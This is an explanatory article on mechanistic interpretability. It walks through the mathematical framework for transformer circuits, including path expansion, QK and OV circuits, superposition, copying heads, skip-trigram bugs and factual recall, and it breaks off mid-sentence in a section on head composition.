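# Transformer circuits and the mathematical framework: how they map a language model's computation, and how far they explain what it knows

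## What is a transformer circuit, and what would it mean to explain a stored fact?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer circuit is a small part of such a network that carries out one identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, but doesn't reveal what any of them do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Their framework, written at Anthropic, underlies most later circuit research on language models.

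Circuits have explained well some of the procedures that language models use, but it is much less clear that they can explain the many facts these models store.

### From prompt to prediction

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and any decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris".

The first step cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of the research on facts, each have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Names often split in odd places. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The Space Needle", which becomes "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". No single token here means the Space Needle, so some part of the model has to combine them.

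An embedding matrix then gives each token a vector, a list of numbers whose length runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The layers update it one after another. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its output to what is already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position *i* after layer *ℓ* as

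$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the output of attention and *m* the output of the MLP. Nothing in the formula overwrites anything. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of weights, which add up to one, over that position and all earlier ones. It then adds a weighted sum of what it reads at those positions to the stream. One set of weight matrices determines where a head attends, and another determines what it adds to the stream when it attends there (the QK and OV circuits of the next section). Only heads move information between positions, and they only move it forwards. The vector at "Eiffel" therefore cannot contain information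 from the "Tower" that follows it, and the last token of a name is the first position where information from the whole name can be combined.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a wider vector, typically four times the width of the stream. The entries in this wider vector are the neurons. The layer passes each one through a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix then brings the result back to the width of the stream. MLP layers contain two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

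After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term from the original embedding and one from every head and every MLP layer. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates this slightly, and most analyses fold it into the neighbouring weights. The prediction is computed from the vector at "of", but the subject's name ends several tokens earlier, at "Tower". For the model to use what it has stored about the Eiffel Tower, some head has to carry information about the subject to the later position.

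### What counts as a circuit

The term "circuit" comes from research on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network. Its nodes are neurons, or combinations of neurons in one layer, and its edges are the weights that join nodes in adjacent layers. Their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responds to curves in a particular orientation. That neuron's inputs include simpler curve detectors from an earlier layer, and the weights from a detector of similar orientation are laid out in the shape of the curve. Detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the neuron. Olah's group then set all the weights by hand according to this reading, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. They also proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects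 of editing its weights, a standard that later work has tried to meet.

The definition of a circuit has to be looser for transformers, because edges can join components in distant layers. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so a head in layer 2 can feed directly into an MLP in layer 20. Researchers now usually start with the computational graph of the whole model, which has an edge from each component to every later one that can take in its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a circuit as a sparse subgraph that is responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes are most often attention heads and whole MLP layers, but more recent work also uses single neurons, or features that a separately trained tool has extracted from the model.

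How much a circuit can explain depends on which nodes and which behaviour the researcher chooses. If the nodes are whole layers, the researcher may find that the MLP in layer 15 matters for the answer "Paris" without learning which of its thousands of neurons matter, or why. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes circuits for a capability, which should reproduce the model's performance across a dataset of similar prompts, from circuits for a single prompt, which trace how the model produced one particular output.

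### Features and superposition

A feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that represents one recognisable property. Projecting a vector onto that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that is strongly active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in pictures or in any of several languages. When researchers forced its activation to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This second result matters because a direction can track a property without affecting the output. Barez and colleagues therefore require the activation both to predict the property and to influence behaviour connected with it.

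A single neuron often represents more than one feature. InceptionV1, for example, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and pointed out that they make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

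They also found a possible reason in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector but the next spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons while still letting later layers tell cars from dogs, as long as the two rarely appear together. The more general superposition hypothesis holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

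A two-dimensional example shows how this could work. Three arrows, each of length one, run from the centre of a clock face towards 12, 4 and 8. Each arrow represents a feature, and any two are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the current vector onto a feature's arrow and applying a ReLU reads that feature back.

| Active features | Projections onto A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
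| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes back perfectly. Two active at once each come back at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The scheme is therefore worthwhile only if the features are rarely active. If each is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs, whereas leaving out the third feature would cause an error on 5%.

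In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on this kind of task, using invented features, and found such arrangements. When features were common, the networks represented the most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest, but when features were rare, they fitted in extra ones by arranging them as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. In the triangle, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension.

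Language models may not do the same, and *Toy Models of Superposition* calls it very unclear what would carry over to them. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they seem, because a rotation is enough to produce them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features at right angles don't overlap, but if both are turned 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from each cause. Barez and colleagues write that superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". A later section returns to this dispute because it affects whether stored facts are readable at all.

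### A rule and a fact

Some prompts contain all the information needed to predict what comes next. Elhage and colleagues made a sequence of random tokens and repeated it three times. From the second round on, one can predict the next token by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. Memorised training text doesn't help, because a long random sequence has almost certainly never appeared in it. The small model they studied contained attention heads that follow this rule, which they named induction heads. The rule is short and applies to any tokens, so a person who understands it can predict the heads' behaviour on sequences that nobody has tried.

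The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" is different because "Paris" doesn't appear in it and can't be derived from its words, so the answer has to come from the model's weights. Researchers usually write a fact like this as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, here (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). If the subject is the Space Needle instead, the attribute is Seattle, which no one could guess from the first triple. Beckmann and Queloz similarly distinguish learning contingent connections, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball, from finding a compact circuit that makes it unnecessary to memorise separate cases.

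Both prompts involve some procedure. In factual recall, which means producing the attribute when the prompt gives only the subject and relation, information has to get from "Tower" to "of", and the route could well be the same for every landmark. Circuit methods suit that part. The remaining step is the lookup, where the weights map this particular name to these particular attributes, and there is no reason to expect that mapping to follow a short rule.

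The model in the random-token experiment had two layers and no MLPs. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis because they had made little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness. Later researchers looked for facts in the MLP layers.

### Three questions about a stored fact

"How does the model know where the Eiffel Tower is?" can be a question about which components the model uses when it recalls the fact (use), which weights hold the fact (storage), or how those weights turn the name into the right answer (lookup). Research papers do not always distinguish these questions, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another.

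Geva and colleagues mostly study how a model uses a stored fact. They blocked attention from the final position to the subject's tokens, a few layers at a time, and in the middle and upper layers this reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. They describe recall in three steps, based on this and related experiments. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many of the subject's attributes, information about the relation reaches the final position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute that fits the relation. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the enriched vector corresponds to words such as "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". These experiments show a good deal about which components take part and in what order, but not how an MLP layer gets from the tokens "Iron Man" to "Marvel".

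In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied where a language model stores facts. They damaged the embedding of a fact's subject, then restored one internal vector at a time, and identified MLP layers in the middle of the model as important for recall. They then altered a single weight matrix in one of those layers so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Changing the model's answer this way does not by itself show that the original fact was stored in that matrix.

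Hase and colleagues used 652 facts in GPT-J to test whether the layer a model uses to recall a fact is also where the fact is stored. If it is, edits should work best in the layer that the restoration experiment identifies. They found no such relationship. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the restoration result for the individual fact raised this only to 94.8%. Edits averaged above 96% of the maximum score at every layer they tried except the last. So editing a layer may change a fact even if the fact was not stored there.

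A successful edit also doesn't explain how the model looks up a fact, although Meng and colleagues hoped it would demonstrate a fine-grained understanding of the storage mechanism. Their method treats the matrix as a table of keys and values. The key is the average neuron activity at the end of the subject's name. An optimiser searches for a value vector that makes the model answer "Paris", and a formula then gives the change to the matrix that inserts the pair with the least disturbance to everything else. None of these steps requires understanding how the existing weights produced "Seattle".

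Even if someone decoded one MLP layer completely and could identify the weights that turn "Space Needle" into "Seattle", the model's answer might still depend mostly on other parts of the model. Geva and colleagues found that upper attention heads often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so the same fact may have more than one source. Only an experiment on the running model can show how much each source contributes.

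## How does the mathematical framework rewrite a transformer as a sum of paths?

Elhage and colleagues set out to read a model's behaviour from its weights, without running the model. A single weight is hard to interpret by itself because it multiplies one entry of a vector whose entries have no labels. The method therefore multiplies matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens. The product is then a table of how strongly each token affects every other token. In a small transformer without MLP layers, a handful of these tables describes nearly everything the model computes apart from the softmax inside attention.

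### The residual stream and virtual weights

Every layer multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get its input, and multiplies its result by another matrix before adding it back. Suppose that layer 1 has internal activations $a$ and adds $W_O^{1}a$ to the stream, and that layer 9 multiplies the stream by $W_I^{9}$. The stream at layer 9 is a sum, so the input to layer 9 is a sum too, and one of its terms is

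$$W_I^{9}\, W_O^{1}\, a$$

The entries of the product $W_I^{9} W_O^{1}$ are the virtual weights from layer 1 to layer 9. The model doesn't compute this product during a normal run, but it works just like a set of direct connections between the two layers. The seven layers in between can add further terms, but they can't change this product.

An attention head uses a small part of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so many pairs of heads can have virtual weights close to zero and barely affect each other. Halfway through a 50-layer model, however, the earlier MLP layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so their signals can interfere.

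The individual coordinates of the stream play no special role in this algebra. If we rotate everything the layers add to the stream by any rotation matrix $R$, and have every layer undo the rotation with $R^{\top}$ when it takes its input, each set of virtual weights becomes $W_I R^{\top} R\, W_O = W_I W_O$. The model's output stays the same, although nearly every number in the stream has changed. Researchers therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, and there is no algebraic reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. It does make sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately.

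Trained models do not quite fit this picture, because in large ones a few coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than any of the others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found such outliers in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters. They then trained a version whose normalisation step treats all directions alike, and rotated its matrices at random. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, hardly changed. Models trained with random rotations built in also learned as well as the ordinary one, so the computation doesn't depend on the special coordinates. The main suspected cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each weight.

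### Attention heads as separate terms

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as joining the outputs of all its heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result as a sum with one term per head. Each head in a layer therefore adds to the residual stream independently of the others.

One head's contribution takes three steps to compute. The head multiplies the vector $x_j$ at each position by a value matrix $W_V$. For each position *i*, it averages the results using the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which say how much position *i* attends to position *j*. Then it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. All three steps are matrix multiplications, so they collapse into one:

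$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j \qquad\text{or, for all positions at once,}\qquad h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\,x$$

In the second version the factor to the left of the symbol ⊗ mixes positions, and the factor to the right acts on the vector at each position. The attention weights come from two further matrices, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(x^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x\right)$$

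Here the softmax runs over position *i* and all earlier ones. (The formula omits a constant scaling factor, which one can absorb into the matrices.)

$W_O$ and $W_V$ always act together, as do $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so Elhage and colleagues treat each pair as one matrix, $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$. Most of the models they studied have 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. In these models, $W_{OV}$ has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, but it is the product of a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix, which have about 98,000 entries in total. Everything a head moves therefore has to pass through the 64 dimensions these two matrices share.

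Given the vectors in the residual stream, $W_{QK}$ alone determines which positions a head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ alone determines what information it moves from those positions. The rest of the framework depends on this separation.

### Multiplying out the layers

The simplest case is a model with no layers at all. It embeds the current token with the matrix $W_E$ and converts the result straight into logits with the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

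$$T = W_U W_E$$

Such a model has access only to the current token, so it can at best approximate bigram statistics, the log-probability of each possible next token given the current one. Every larger transformer contains the same product, which Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, because the embedding of the current token is still in the residual stream when the unembedding acts on it. In larger models, the direct path fills in what the other parts leave out, and it seems to handle pairs that no general rule of grammar would predict, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

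Adding one layer of attention heads puts a third factor in the middle:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E)$$

The identity matrix $\mathrm{Id}$ stands for leaving something as it is, so the first term in the middle bracket is the stream passing through the layer unchanged. Multiplying the brackets out gives

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

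This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for each complete path from a token to the logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 paths, the direct one and one through each head. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure earlier. Their own contribution was to use it for reverse engineering.

Each head's path contains two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$, gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier token. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, gives the change in every logit if the head puts all its attention on a particular token. With more layers, heads can also feed into later heads, which makes the later heads' QK circuits more complicated.

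The softmax inside $A^h$ is the only part of this formula that is not linear. If we record the attention patterns from one run of the model and hold them fixed in a second run on the same text, $A^h$ becomes a table of constants and the logits become a linear function of the tokens. Swapping one earlier token for another while the patterns stay fixed then changes each head's contribution by its attention weight on that token's position times the difference between the two tokens' entries in the OV circuit. In a normal run, the swap would usually change the attention weights too, an effect this calculation leaves out.

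### A worked example

Take a vocabulary of five tokens, "keep", "in", "at", "mind" and "bay", and a model with a single head. The prompt is "keep in". The numbers below are invented, but a trained model's tables have the same form. For the two tokens that matter here, the QK circuit contains these scores:

| Current token | keep | in | at | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
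| at | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OV circuit contains these changes in the logits:

| Attended token | keep | in | at | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| in | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| at | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At the position of "in", the head can attend to "keep", with a score of 2, or to "in" itself, with a score of 0. The softmax gives "keep" a weight of $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$, which is 0.88, and "in" the remaining 0.12. The head then adds 0.88 times the "keep" row of the OV circuit and 0.12 times the "in" row. Suppose the direct path adds 1 to "mind" when the current token is "in", and 1 to "bay" when it is "at", since "in mind" and "at bay" are common pairs.

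| Contribution after "keep in" | keep | in | at | mind | bay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.88 × "keep" row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| 0.12 × "in" row | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total logit | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 3.64 | 2.64 |
| Probability | 2% | 2% | 2% | 69% | 25% |

Without the head, the direct path would give "mind" 40% and "bay" 15% after "keep in". The head makes "mind", the right answer, more likely, but it also raises "bay" to 25%, although "keep in bay" isn't an English phrase. After "keep at", the two words' probabilities are swapped, so the head wrongly raises "mind" from 15% to 25%.

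### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

Elhage and colleagues call a pattern like "keep … in mind" a skip-trigram. It consists of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token whose logit changes, with any amount of text between the first two. They describe a one-layer attention-only model as a bigram model combined with one skip-trigram model for each head.

The mistake in the example comes from the way a head represents its skip-trigrams. If *a* is the earlier token, *b* the current one and *c* the next one, the head's effect has roughly the form

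$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

where the first factor comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit. No term depends on all three tokens. Once the head attends to "keep", it raises "mind" and "bay" in the same proportion whether the current token is "in" or "at". A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In the example only the direct path tells the two apart.

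A second head would solve the problem, since one could attend from "in" to "keep" and make "mind" more likely, while the other attended from "at" to "keep" and made "bay" more likely. But a layer has a limited number of heads and many phrases to cover, and Elhage and colleagues think sharing a head is probably a good compromise for the model overall. They found such bugs very often in the expanded tables of trained models, but did not measure how much they reduce accuracy. They expect other components to mask some of the bugs in larger models. The weights show why "bay" was so likely after "keep in", which would have been hard to explain from the model's output alone.

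The restriction to pairs is a general property of attention. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* that a single layer of attention without the softmax can represent any function in which each item adds up separate effects from all the others, provided the vectors are wide enough to give every item its own dimension. In their formula, an effect's strength depends on both items, but its content depends only on the item being attended to, which is the same division as between the QK and OV circuits. They propose a different module, HyperAttention, for effects that depend on three or more items.

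The softmax causes another problem for reading skip-trigrams from the tables. The attention weights add up to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose that a sixth token has a score of 4 with "in", and that its row in the OV circuit contains only zeros. If that token also appears before "in", attention to "keep" falls from 0.88 to 0.12 and the boost to "mind" falls from 2.64 to 0.35, even though the entries for "keep", "in" and "mind" haven't changed. A head could be switched off in computer code this way, for example, if it attends to a token that is common there and has no effect on its output. So a one-layer model isn't strictly a sum of skip-trigrams, and a single pair of entries isn't enough to tell how much a skip-trigram matters in real text. Elhage and colleagues mention in a technical note that attention depends on all the available tokens, but they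 don't pursue the consequences.

For the same reason, a QK entry is meaningful only relative to the others in its row. Adding 5 to every score for the current token "in" would not change any of its attention weights. There is no obvious way to compare the scores for "in" with those for "at", so searching the whole table for the largest QK entries can be misleading.

### How many heads copy?

When Elhage and colleagues searched the tables of trained one-layer models for large entries, they mostly found copying. In most heads, attending to a token raises the logit of that same token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK circuits favour earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of these patterns depend on how the tokeniser splits words. The name "Ralph" is one token when a space comes before it, but becomes "R" and "alph" when there is no space, for example after an opening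 quotation mark. Some heads partly specialise in attending from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and raising the logit of "alph".

To count the copying heads without inspecting billions of entries, the researchers turned to eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV circuit $M$ is a combination of tokens $v$ for which $Mv = \lambda v$, where the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination of tokens raises the logits of the same combination. This could be a group of plural words that all make one another more likely, or a single word in several spellings. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses a one-number summary of this kind:

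$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

The score is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix should score near zero, because its positive and negative eigenvalues tend to balance. The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the table. A product $AB$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $BA$, so the eigenvalues can be computed from a 64 × 64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows and columns.

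By this kind of measure, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were clearly copying, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables by hand. But the statistic can be wrong about individual tokens. For example, in a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, suppose attending to A changes the logits of A and B by −1 and +3, and attending to B changes them by −2 and +4. The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score of 1, even though attending to A makes A less likely. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the effects of each token on itself (here −1 and 4). Positive eigenvalues therefore show that a head copies on average, and Elhage and colleagues regard them as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

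*Copy Suppression* (2023) looked at the diagonal directly for L10H7, a head in GPT-2 that does the opposite of copying. GPT-2 has MLP layers, so the analysis passed each token through the first of them before applying the head's matrices. If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, each token should lower its own logit the most. In 78% of the cases on real text where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. This supports the framework, because a table calculated from the weights predicted what a head deep inside a full language model would do.

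### What the tables show about knowledge

Copying applies to any token, but other large entries in the tables are about particular things in the world. For example, Elhage and colleagues found the skip-trigram "Israel … K → nes", in which a "K" makes "nes" more likely if "Israel" appeared earlier, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. They note that such entries are hard to interpret without already knowing the fact, and suggest typing them into a search engine.

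For this small model, path expansion largely answers all three questions about a stored fact. It identifies the head involved, the relevant entries in the QK and OV circuits, and the lookup, in which "K" attends to "Israel" and "Israel" raises the logit of "nes". But these entries hold less than a triple of subject, relation and attribute, because nothing in them represents "parliament". The OV entry applies whenever the head attends to "Israel", whichever token it attends from, just as "keep" raises the logit of "bay" even in the wrong phrase.

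The association between "Israel" and "nes" also shares its weights with other associations. Each entry in an OV circuit is the dot product of two lists of 64 numbers, one for the attended token and one for the token whose logit changes. The list for "Israel" helps determine how attending to it changes the logits of all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the list for "nes" helps determine how its logit changes when the head attends to any of them. Changing an underlying weight to alter this association would therefore alter many others.

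The main difficulty is the number of entries. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's expanded OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries (50,000 × 50,000), and the model has 12 heads. The entries are not all independent, because 6.4 million numbers (two sets of 50,000 lists of 64 numbers) determine the whole table. But nobody has found a way to shorten the table into something a person could learn. Elhage and colleagues write that they understand the model in the way one might "look at a large database and understand what it means to query it". They see no mystery left in the algorithm, but there is far too much content for anyone to hold in their head.

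Later work explains where these entries come from. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer early in its training. Their model has no separate embedding, so the rows and columns of its matrices correspond to tokens from the start. After *s* steps with a small learning rate *η*, the output matrix is close to

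$$s\,\eta\,\bar{B}, \qquad \bar{B}_{ij} = P(i)\,P(j \mid i) - \frac{P(i)}{|\mathcal{V}|}$$

where $P(i)$ is the frequency of token *i* in the training text, $P(j \mid i)$ is the probability that *j* comes directly after it, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. These are bigram statistics again, though as plain frequencies and not as logarithms. The value matrices also depend on a second table, which measures how often one token appears anywhere earlier in the text before another, and could link a country to its capital. Their leading term grows with $\eta^2$ and that of the query-key matrices with $\eta^4$, so with a small learning rate the bigrams come first, then the associations over longer distances, and only then the attention patterns that select among them.

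Im and colleagues found that the weights of a model trained on natural text matched these formulas closely, even somewhat beyond the early stage of training. This supports the view that the tables store associations. It also suggests that the tables are so hard to summarise because they are, to a first approximation, statistics of the training text, and a summary could be short only if the text itself followed short rules.

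A recent experiment gives some idea of which parts of the weights are easy to read. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three small language models to predict text one character at a time, one each on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters, and English. He gave the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of their four middle blocks but withheld the embedding and unembedding. In all 15 runs, Claude's answers included the head that copies. When asked about the training language, Claude said English every time, which was right for only one of the three models.

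Without the embedding and unembedding, we can't attach tokens to the ends of the tables, so we would expect this result from the framework. However, in the study by Takehi and colleagues that Kundu set out to replicate, GPT-6 Astra named the language correctly in all six attempts on a similar set of networks. The middle blocks probably do contain traces of the training text, and copying may be easier to recognise.

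### What the framework leaves out

The derivation above ignores biases, the constants that a layer adds regardless of its input. This omission is harmless because adding a dimension to the stream that always equals 1 turns the biases into ordinary weights.

In the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, information about position enters only when a head computes its queries and keys, so it affects where heads attend but not what information they move. A few heads in their one-layer models attend mainly by position, for example to the previous token. Many other models add a position vector to the embedding. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) writes out the expansion for a one-layer, single-head model of this kind, in which the QK and OV circuits each split into a part that depends on tokens and a part that depends on position.

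Layer normalisation is a bigger problem. Before a layer takes its input, it subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and bias. Everything except the division can be merged exactly into the neighbouring weights. The division multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends on the text and position, which Elhage and colleagues treat as a variable weight on all the paths through the layer. The transformer can still be written as a sum of paths, but paths through different layers are no longer easy to compare.

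Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect on a logit by multiplying its output by the unembedding, with the final normalisation held at its value from the full run. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared this estimate with the result of subtracting the head's output and normalising again. Across the heads of GPT-2 Small, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the true effect.

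They also showed that models can work without this normalisation. They replaced the varying standard deviation with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2 with a small loss of accuracy, and the estimate was exact in the resulting version of GPT-2 Small. The framework's algebra describes such a model better than the original GPT-2.

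The largest omission by far is the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues note that they can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with the MLP layers.

Path expansion works up to the entrance of an MLP layer. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, the total input to the neurons is

$$a_{\text{pre}} = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_I W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \left(W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\right)$$

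The expansion of a neuron's input has the same form as the expansion of the logits, with the neurons' input weights $W_I$ in place of the unembedding. It gives the amount by which each token excites or inhibits a neuron, either through the direct path or through a head that attends to the token. The neurons' outputs also affect the logits linearly, and the product of the unembedding and the layer's output weights gives the effect of each neuron on every logit. But the expansion stops at the neuron's nonlinearity, because the neuron's output is no longer the sum of what each path would produce separately. If one path contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −3, the neuron receives −1 and outputs 0, whereas applying the ReLU to each path separately would give 2 and 0, which add up to 2.

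*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (2023) proves that an MLP layer with *n* neurons can be written as *n* attention heads of dimension one, with an extra token and an unusual mask. A model with a 768-dimensional residual stream would usually need 3,072 such heads per layer. But this only moves the MLP's nonlinearity into the heads' attention patterns. Freezing those patterns makes the rest linear, but it also fixes how strongly each neuron is active, which is what needs explaining.

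Elhage and colleagues thought the best approach was the one researchers had used for image models, which was to find out what each neuron represents, what activates it and what it affects. They had some reason for optimism, because a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately should encourage features to align with individual neurons. But they found few neurons they could interpret, mostly about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. In February 2023 Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, added a comment calling the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. He and his co-authors had suspected that superposition was the cause.

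## How do attention heads combine to carry out an algorithm?

In a one-layer model, a head's attention pattern depends only on the tokens and their positions. In a model with two attention layers, the second-layer heads also receive what the first-layer heads added to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. In the small two-layer models they studied, its main use was to create induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

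### Three kinds of composition

A head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get its queries, keys and values, and an earlier head's output can affect all three. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the query at the current position. In K-composition, it changes the keys at the positions the later head could attend to. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, it changes the values, which changes what information the later head moves.

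V-composition shows up when we multiply out the layers to get the logits. For two attention layers the result is

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U W_E + \sum_{h} A^h \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\right) + \sum_{h_1,\,h_2} \left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right) \otimes \left(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\right)$$

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers, and the last sum runs over every pair of a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$. Each pair acts like an extra head with its own attention pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix, so Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 24 real heads and 144 virtual ones, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

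Q- and K-composition act inside the softmax that produces $A^{h_2}$, so to see them we have to expand the attention scores instead. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position *i* and $r_i$ the sum of everything the first-layer heads have added there. The score that a second-layer head gives to position *j* from position *i* is

$$(e_i + r_i)^{\top} W_{QK}\,(e_j + r_j) = \underbrace{e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{neither}} + \underbrace{r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{e_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j}_{\text{both}}$$

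A one-layer model has only the term marked "neither". The others let a head attend to a token because of what surrounds it.

### Measuring composition

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues calculated a score from the weights of each pair. For K-composition it is

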